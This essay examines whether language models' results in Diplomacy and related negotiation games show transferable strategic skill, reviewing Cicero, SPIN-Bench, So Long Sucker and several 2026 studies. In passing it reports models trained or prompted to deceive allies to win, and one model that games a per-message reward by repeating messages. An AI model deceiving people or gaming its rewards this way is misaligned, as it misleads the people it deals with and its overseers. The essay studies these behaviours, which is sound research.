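Lorè and colleagues tested whether cheap talk makes language models behave more steadily. Pairs of agents running the same small model played ten rounds of one of four two-player games, choosing A or B each round. The games ranged from the prisoner's dilemma, scored as in the earlier example, to Harmony, in which A is always the better choice. In half the pairs, each agent first wrote one sentence to the other. The researchers ran 19,200 pairs and measured how often an agent switched between A and B from one round to the next.

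| Model | Switching without messages | Switching with messages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 94% | 11% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 92% | 18% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 37% | 29% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 32% | 17% |
| Average | 63.8% | 18.9% |

The average fell steeply mainly because two models behaved oddly without messages. Over 90% of the Qwen agents without messages switched in every round, even in Harmony, where switching only lost them points. Messages also raised the average score by 0.4 to 1.0 points a round, depending on the game.

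The content of the messages didn't always matter. In a follow-up, Lorè and colleagues replayed recorded games with different text in place of the partner's latest message, and estimated how much each text reduced switching. For Falcon, unrelated text reduced switching about as much as the real message did (4.8 percentage points against 4.4). For Qwen, the real message reduced it more (12.9 points against 7.4). A model can therefore act differently after a message without learning anything from it.

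A steady agent also isn't necessarily playing well, since one that betrays its partner in every round never switches, and a sensible player may switch after being betrayed. The experiment shows that even one sentence can change how small models play, but it doesn't show what they would gain from a longer conversation.

### Promises that are expensive to break

Governments can make their words more believable by putting their reputation or money behind them. In a 1997 paper, Fearon distinguished "tying hands" from "sinking costs". A leader who publicly promises to defend an ally ties their own hands, because breaking the promise would be embarrassing. A government that sends troops to the ally's border sinks a cost, because it pays for the deployment whether or not it ends up fighting.

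Suppose being believed is worth 8 to a sincere government and 4 to one that is bluffing. If sending troops costs 3, doing so doesn't show whether a government is sincere, because both would send them. If it costs 5, only the sincere government would send them. A public promise would also deter the bluffer if breaking it meant losing 6, but the sincere government would lose nothing, because it intends to keep its word.

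Diplomacy players can sink costs on the board, for example by pulling an army back from a border where it would have been useful. Tying hands is harder when all talks are private. If Austria breaks a promise to Turkey, the other players see Austria's orders but not the promise. Turkey can complain to them, but Austria can deny having promised anything. Duffy and colleagues' models can make public promises because they can write to all the players at once, but they have no voters or parliament to embarrass them if they break one.

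### Thirteen days at Camp David

In September 1978 President Carter spent thirteen days at Camp David with the leaders of Egypt and Israel. The two leaders got on badly, so they mostly didn't negotiate face to face. American officials wrote a draft agreement and revised it in response to each side's objections, going through more than twenty drafts. The leaders had advisers with them who could examine the wording and suggest alternatives.

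Little of this is possible in five minutes of private messages, but a test could add much of it.

| Part of real talks | What it adds | How a test could include it |
|---|---|---|
| Public statements | Everyone knows who broke a promise | Messages to all players that stay on display |
| Conferences | All parties hear the same offer | Conversations among three or more players |
| Mediators | Someone can propose terms that neither side wants to suggest first | A participant with no units, scored on whether the parties agree |
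| Inspection | Each side can check what the other is hiding | Some hidden units, which players can agree to reveal |
| Staff work | Specialists find problems before leaders commit | A team of people or models for each power |
| Months of drafting | The parties can clarify vague terms and find trades | A shared text that players revise over several turns |

Conferences would be among the easiest to add, since the board game already lets players talk in groups. Mattlin's classes tried mediators and two-person teams. Inspection would require a bigger change, because players can normally see every unit. It is easy to allow public statements but harder to penalise players for breaking them. An organiser could take points from anyone who broke a public promise, but would then need a judge to decide what counted as breaking it.

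Group talks would also have required changes to Cicero, because a promise made to Italy in a conference would also change what everyone else in the room expected. When Cicero predicted Italy's orders, it used only its own conversation with Italy, since Italy couldn't have read its conversations with other players. To allow for deals it couldn't see, it sampled 1,000 combinations of the other players' orders and gave more weight to those that coordinating players would be likely to choose.

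### Who benefits from a five-minute limit?

Short turns can hide a program's mistakes. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that Cicero's errors didn't make players more suspicious partly because of time pressure and partly because people make similar errors. Experts who checked Cicero's messages before filtering found that 13% were inconsistent with the board. In a separate test, the nonsense filters caught 83% of nonsense messages.

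A player with a day to reply could compare each message with the map and ask Cicero to explain anything strange. Bakhtin and colleagues warn that such explanations are hard for a program to give and can lead to more mistakes. A language model also tends to imitate its own earlier messages, so one incoherent message makes another more likely.

A program can also read and answer six people in the time a person needs for one. Cicero sent fewer messages than it received, so it doesn't seem to have used this speed to flood the other players. It may still have benefited from answering everyone promptly while its opponents had to choose whom to ignore.

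Short turns leave little time to build a relationship, something a capable system might do well. Cicero probably wouldn't have gained much from more time, because it planned its messages only around the current turn. Its planner also had little control over when to ask a question, explain a past move or reveal information. A current language model can choose when to do these things and can reread every earlier conversation before it replies, so a five-minute limit may hide more of its ability than it hid of Cicero's.

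We can't tell from the existing games which effect is larger. Cicero still won most games when Wongkamjan and colleagues allowed ten minutes a turn, but those games differed from Meta's in other ways too. Ten minutes is also short compared with the one to three days a turn can last on slower websites and in games by post.

Researchers could randomly assign the same players and program to games with either five minutes or a full day per turn. If the program's advantage shrank in the slow games, the time limit had probably been helping it. The organisers would have to stop players from using the extra time to consult an AI.

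### Do models reassure people enough?

Building trust takes more than proposing moves. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* compares how people and models build it. The researchers used a language model to label each message in 4,000 online games between people for eight tactics. Three concern the game itself: discussing moves, sharing information about other players, and giving reasons. The other five are building rapport, apologising, complimenting, reassuring and sharing personal thoughts.

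Players who used more of any tactic tended to gain more supply centres that year. The link was strongest for discussing moves (a correlation of 0.24) and weakest for personal thoughts (0.13). But players who wrote more used more of every tactic. After the researchers accounted for the amount of writing, discussing moves and building rapport were still linked to larger gains, while reassurance was linked to smaller ones. Reassurance may not be the cause, since players may offer more of it when an alliance is already in trouble.

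The researchers then picked 1,000 points in these games and had three models, with 8 to 24 billion parameters, write a reply in place of one of the players. The most persistent difference was that all three models offered less reassurance and shared fewer personal thoughts than people did. Training the models on messages from players who had gained centres made their replies more like people's, especially in rapport, compliments and apologies, but much of the gap in reassurance and personal thoughts remained.

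A single reply is a poor test of relationship-building, however. The model was given the recent conversation and the latest orders, while the person it replaced had played the whole game. The models also didn't play on, so it isn't known whether sounding more human would have won them any centres, and the results for reassurance suggest it might not have.

### Can talking make a strong player worse?

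In *SPIN-Bench*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models play Diplomacy with and without negotiation. In one set of games, the tested model played Russia, and three other models controlled two powers each. The table shows how many supply centres the tested model held at the end.

| Tested model | Without negotiation | With negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 17 | 10 |
| o1-preview | 15 | 11 |
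| DeepSeek-R1 | 16 | 16 |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 17 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 7 | 8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 5 |

Yao and colleagues conclude that intense social interaction can disrupt the planning of otherwise capable models such as o1, but their results are weak evidence for this. They seem to have run one game per model in each condition, and a single lucky stab can move several supply centres. The average across the six models hardly changed, from 11.7 centres to 11.2. The models are also old now.

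Muddled planning does not seem to explain why o1 attacked less when it could negotiate. In the same games, its attacks succeeded 83% of the time, up from 44% without negotiation, and its ordinary moves also succeeded more often. It may have attacked less because it had made friends, or because the other players used the talks to organise against it.

In separate games with negotiation, o1 sent about nine peaceful messages for every hostile one. The other players accepted 67% of its proposals, the highest rate of any model. But Yao and colleagues could count a proposal as accepted if the recipient didn't object, so the rate partly measures how agreeable the replies were.

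Duffy and colleagues found a similar pattern with newer models. Without conversation, o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points on their benchmark, a gap that chance would produce only about 2% of the time if the two were equally good. With conversation, the gap was 0.65 points, which could easily be chance. The other players stayed friendlier towards o3 as it grew than they did towards Kimi-K2, and Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3 may have been reluctant to take territory from its allies.

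If so, conversation lowered o3's score without making it a worse planner. Outside the game, a negotiator who leaves an ally's territory alone may be doing what their government wants. Researchers could test for this restraint by running a model from the same position many times, with and without a conversation beforehand. Duffy and colleagues' software can already replay a single turn up to 120 times. If the model captured an ally's undefended centre without a conversation but left it alone after a friendly one, and its other orders stayed just as sound, the talks would have changed its aims rather than worsened its planning.

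## Does success in Diplomacy predict strategic skill elsewhere?

A model that doesn't attack its allies' territory can lose points at Diplomacy and still be a good negotiator. A model can also score well without negotiating well, because it makes clever moves or because the rules of its league suit it. Concluding from a score that a model would negotiate well elsewhere requires assuming that the score comes from a skill, that the skill is negotiation, and that the model would still have it under different rules.

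Each assumption adds doubt. Suppose an analyst is 95% sure that a Diplomacy score reflects skill. If it does, they are 60% sure that the skill is negotiation, and if it is, 50% sure that it would help in trade talks. They should then be less than 30% sure (0.95 × 0.6 × 0.5) that all three are true.

| Assumption | How it could be wrong | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| The score comes from a skill | Luck, weak opponents or a helpful prompt produced it | Many games, varied opponents, several prompts |
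| The skill is negotiation | The system won through its moves or its speed | The same system with and without messages |
| The skill carries over | It depends on this game's rules | The same system in other games and in real talks |

Cicero's average score of 25.8% over 40 games is unlikely to be due to luck. Luck would matter most if one player took all the points in every game, and even then an average player would score that high only about 2% of the time. It is much less clear what the result shows about negotiation.

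### Meta's claim and the moves behind it

When Meta AI presented Cicero, it described building trust, negotiating and cooperating as "the only way to win". Its blog called the program a breakthrough towards AI that has mastered negotiation, persuasion and cooperation with people. In Meta's examples, Cicero suggests a better move to a player called Adam and uses its relationships with other players to keep him in check. A skilled negotiator does these things, but Meta chose the examples, and they don't show how often Cicero negotiated this way or whether doing so decided any games.

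Meta's own earlier work suggests that "the only way to win" is too strong. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy* reports that SearchBot ranked in the top 2% of human players in anonymous games without messaging on a popular website. SearchBot still needed other players' support, but had to get it by predicting what they would do.

Cicero's planner grew out of this research. In games among copies of Cicero, the content of its messages made little measurable difference, so its score is better evidence that it could plan around other people than that it could persuade them. Its messages were still good enough for people in the league to keep working with it, which was far from certain in 2022. The other six players might have united against a program that wrote nonsense.

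### Would it work on another map?

The scientists Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis discussed Meta's claim in Communications of the ACM three days after the announcement. They were impressed, and thought Cicero combined language and action more deeply than any earlier AI system. But it had played only blitz Diplomacy, the game its builders had designed it for.

Marcus and Davis imagined giving Cicero, a program that plays Diplomacy, a map of Europe in 1400 or adding units that travel by air. They expected human players to adapt, but guessed that Cicero would need retraining almost from scratch. AlphaZero, a program that mastered Go and chess by playing itself, could learn to play on a larger Go board with little extra human work. Cicero had learned from records of human games and conversations, so its builders would have to wait for people to play another 125,000 games on the new map. Marcus and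 Davis also doubted that much of Cicero's design would carry over to bidding in bridge, negotiating a work schedule or planning a wedding.

They based this judgement on Cicero's design, since they hadn't run the program on a new map. It seems right about Cicero, but it applies less well to general language models. GPT-4 could play Welfare Diplomacy without new training when given the new rules in its prompt. But a single aggressive player could exploit its agents, so being able to play a new game is weak evidence of playing it well.

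### Did the format win the games?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and plays Diplomacy, argued in *On the Diplomacy AI* (2022) that Cicero was heavily optimised for the conditions in which it succeeded. He thought the short turns and anonymity helped it, and that many people adjust badly to a game that stops in the game year 1908. He didn't expect Cicero to do well at the world championships, with full-length turns.

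Mowshowitz's most interesting argument is that Cicero benefited from people's fear of revenge, though it rarely took any. A player who betrays someone has to worry that the victim will spend the rest of the game trying to make them lose. People who thought Cicero was human were just as cautious with it, so it got this benefit without using units to punish anyone. Once players know that a program won't retaliate, they can attack it whenever they see an opening.

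He based much of this on a video of one person playing Russia against six copies of the program. The player got into trouble early. He had agreed with Austria to stay out of Galicia, but when Austria stopped answering, he feared an attack and moved in, which probably started the war that nearly eliminated him. In spring 1904 he began asking himself what a bot would do, and his position improved, though he also had some lucky turns.

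One game isn't enough to show how often Cicero retaliated, and some of Mowshowitz's other claims look doubtful. He thought Cicero's tactics were mediocre, but Meta's SearchBot and Diplodocus beat most human players through tactics alone. He also listed as an advantage that Cicero didn't give away an attack by going silent, but Zijlstra, the expert who helped build it, later said it often went silent before attacking.

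Meta's team agreed with him about time. Answering questions on Reddit as MetaAI_Official, they said they had first aimed for games with 24-hour turns. They switched to five-minute turns because slow games can take months and they couldn't collect enough of them. They expected slow games to be harder for Cicero, partly because people write longer messages in them. So the short turns probably helped Cicero, even though Meta chose them for a practical reason.

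The game format probably doesn't fully explain Cicero's success, because Cicero also did well in Wongkamjan and colleagues' games, where turns were longer and players knew they faced a computer. But several copies of Cicero played in each of those games.

### Real negotiations may favour machines too

An advantage that comes from the game's format still applies in real negotiations that share that format. A reader commenting on Mowshowitz's post gave attention as an example. Cicero could hold detailed conversations with six people at once, and a much more capable system might do the same with everyone whose decisions matter.

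Some ordinary bargaining resembles Cicero's league. A retailer's program could haggle in writing with ten thousand customers at once, for a few minutes each. Most customers would deal with it once and want to finish quickly. A result from blitz Diplomacy is more relevant to this kind of haggling than to treaty negotiations, where named delegations have months to check each other's claims. Unlike Diplomacy players, however, the retailer's customers can shop elsewhere.

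If a program wins at Diplomacy because it writes six careful messages in the time a person writes one, its score is evidence of speed rather than better judgement about whom to trust. Speed is a real source of power, but the other side can match it by using a program too. Good judgement would still be an advantage when both sides use programs.

### When a longer game reverses the ranking

A small rule change can change how players rank. In 1950 John Nash, who devised the bargaining solution described earlier, and three other game theorists designed the four-player game So Long Sucker. To win, a player must eventually betray an ally. *So Long Sucker*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes 162 games from January 2026 that tested four language models.

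With three chips per player, games lasted about 17 turns, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B won 67% of them, while Google's Gemini 3 Flash won 9%. With seven chips, games lasted about 54 turns. *Deception Scales*, the test's results page, reports that Gemini won 90% of these longer games and that GPT-OSS's win rate fell sharply. Results in the short games therefore did not predict which of the two models would win more of the long ones.

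*Deception Scales* concludes that simple tests underestimate the risk from deceptive models. That fits Gemini's results, but the same short test greatly overestimated GPT-OSS. GPT-OSS also never used the tool that let models think privately before they spoke, which may have mattered more in a long game. The reversal might therefore reflect how each model used the software as much as its skill at betrayal.

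### A simpler game where talk matters more

O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperate to Compete*, built a game to test negotiation more directly. They argue that Diplomacy's complexity makes planning ability matter more than coordination with other players, so they simplified the board game Risk instead. Four players compete for 12 territories. Each has a secret goal of controlling two regions at opposite corners of the map and sees only the territories it owns or borders.

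On each turn, a player can open one private conversation of up to eight messages and can also place troops on another player's territory to help that player. Deals are not binding, dice rolls determine the outcome of battles, and the first player to reach its goal wins.

The researchers recruited 40 people from the University of California, Berkeley, who played 82 games in total, with one person facing three AI agents in each. The researchers then ran games among AI agents alone from the same 82 starting positions. The "mixed models" in the table are six models from Google, OpenAI and xAI, assigned at random. Four equally skilled players would each win 25% of the time.

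| | People | Mixed models | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 41.5% | 22.0% | 44.6% |
| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 83.5% | 94.0% | 96.0% |
| Deals accepted without a counteroffer | 56.3% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
| Promises to send troops, per deal | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Agreements kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |

People and Gemini 3.1 Pro won about equally often, but Gemini promised troops about eight times as often per deal as people did and usually accepted the first offer. A player's win rate is therefore a poor guide to how it negotiates. Someone choosing an AI to represent them would want to know whether it gives things away, and two players with the same win rate can differ greatly on that.

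The paper's abstract describes people as significantly less reliable than the AI agents, but the detailed results support this only for Gemini. The gap between people and the mixed models, 65.4% against 70.2%, could easily be due to chance.

O'Neill and colleagues next changed one agent at a time and ran it from 162 starting positions against unchanged agents.

| Change to the agent | Games won |
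|---|---|
| None | 22.2% |
| It can't negotiate | 12.3% |
| It should deal with only one partner | 16.7% |
| It should bargain harder | 30.9% |
| It should seek more military support | 30.9% |
| It should deceive when necessary | 32.7% |

Losing the ability to negotiate cut an agent's win rate by almost half. This effect was much clearer than the one Wongkamjan and colleagues found when they replaced Cicero's messages with random ones, although the two experiments used different systems and measures of success. If O'Neill and colleagues are right about Diplomacy, a program could top the game's rankings through planning but do much worse in a game that depends more on talk.

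A few extra instructions also raised the win rate by 9 or 10 percentage points, much as rewriting the prompt had in Duffy and colleagues' benchmark. But the agents in these games reached a deal in about 94% of their negotiations, which made them easy targets for a tougher or more deceptive player. People haggle more and might be harder to exploit. The researchers also made five comparisons, and chance alone would produce differences this large between 1% and 10% of the time, so any one of the differences could be due to luck.

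They didn't test whether players who do well in their game also do well in Diplomacy. They leave that question for future work, along with transfer to the television game *Survivor*.

### What a model learned from training on Diplomacy

Training offers another way to look for transfer, because researchers can see what a model picks up from the game. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-235B, a large open model, on full-press Diplomacy. The model played through Duffy and colleagues' software, and the researchers adjusted it towards whatever earned more reward. Their two training runs produced 6,400 game records and cost about $30,000.

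The model's score improved in one run and stalled in the other. Only in the run that improved did the model learn to use the command that ends a phase of the game. This difference appeared in the records at the sixth of 25 training steps, three steps before the scores separated. An important difference between the runs was therefore the ability to operate the software, which someone comparing only the final scores might have mistaken for better diplomacy.

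To find out what else had changed, Yan and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a language model's internal activity into thousands of features that often match recognisable ideas. Over the successful run, the model increasingly wrote as Napoleon or gave itself royal titles. It also changed how it talked about dividing the map into spheres of influence. Volunteers became 52 percentage points better at distinguishing early games from late ones when told to look for talk of spheres of influence, and 35 points better when told to look for imperial role-play.

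A model can learn both to divide territory and to pose as a historical figure such as Napoleon from the same games of Diplomacy. Dividing territory might be useful in other negotiations, but the role-play probably wouldn't be, even if it does no harm in the game. The model's score won't show which one helped.

The researchers then took ten of the behaviours they had found and gave them as instructions to a version of the model that hadn't trained on the game. Its average score as France rose 14.2%, from 38.2 to 43.7. They report that chance would produce such a difference only 0.6% of the time, but that figure is consistent with 20 games in each condition, and they describe ten. With ten games, it would be about 5%, if the spreads they give are standard deviations. The gain was also only in Diplomacy, so it doesn't show that the same advice would help elsewhere.

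One habit did spread beyond what the training rewarded. The model earned 1 point for each supply centre it gained and 0.02 for each message it sent while units were moving, so 50 messages earned as much as one centre. It learned to send the same message repeatedly, then began to write duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. This happened within Diplomacy, but it suggests that the habits a model carries from the game into other negotiations may not be the useful ones.

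### Testing for transfer directly

Neither O'Neill and colleagues nor Yan and colleagues tested a model trained on Diplomacy in any other negotiation. A fairly simple test would be to train one copy of a model on Diplomacy and another, for just as long, on a complicated game with no bargaining, then compare them on new negotiations. The second copy matters because practice with any long game may teach a model to use its software properly, which would help with almost any task.

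The new negotiations should differ from Diplomacy in one respect at a time. Welfare Diplomacy would test whether the trained model can find a settlement that helps everyone. GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in Payne's two sets of scenarios, so games with and without a stated deadline would test whether the trained model still judges well under time pressure. If it improved in only some of these games, researchers would learn which parts of its skill depend on Diplomacy's rules.

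An easier approach is to compare how the same models rank in several games, but this needs a fair number of models. With only four, their rankings in two unrelated games would match exactly by chance one time in 24.

It also needs a check for general ability, because a newer and larger model tends to be better at most things. Suppose that models' scores in Diplomacy and in trade negotiations have a correlation of 0.7, which sounds like good evidence that one predicts the other. But suppose that both also have a correlation of 0.8 with scores on a mathematics test. The partial correlation estimates how closely Diplomacy and trade scores go together among models that are equally good at mathematics:

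(a − b × c) / √((1 − b²)(1 − c²))

Here a is the correlation between Diplomacy and trade scores, b between Diplomacy and mathematics scores, and c between trade and mathematics scores. The result is (0.7 − 0.64) / 0.36, or about 0.17. Diplomacy scores would then add little to what the mathematics test predicted. If b and c were only 0.3, the result would be 0.67, and Diplomacy would measure something useful that the mathematics test did not.

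The same method could show whether different games of deception measure the same ability. In *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, Patel (2026) had models play Blood on the Clocktower, in which a secret evil team tries to survive everyone else's suspicions. He argues that the game reveals abilities that no other benchmark he knows of shows clearly. The evil players know their teammates from the start and share a goal with them, whereas allies in Diplomacy remain rivals. A model could therefore be very good at keeping up a lie with a loyal partner but fail to notice that an ally in Diplomacy is about to attack it.
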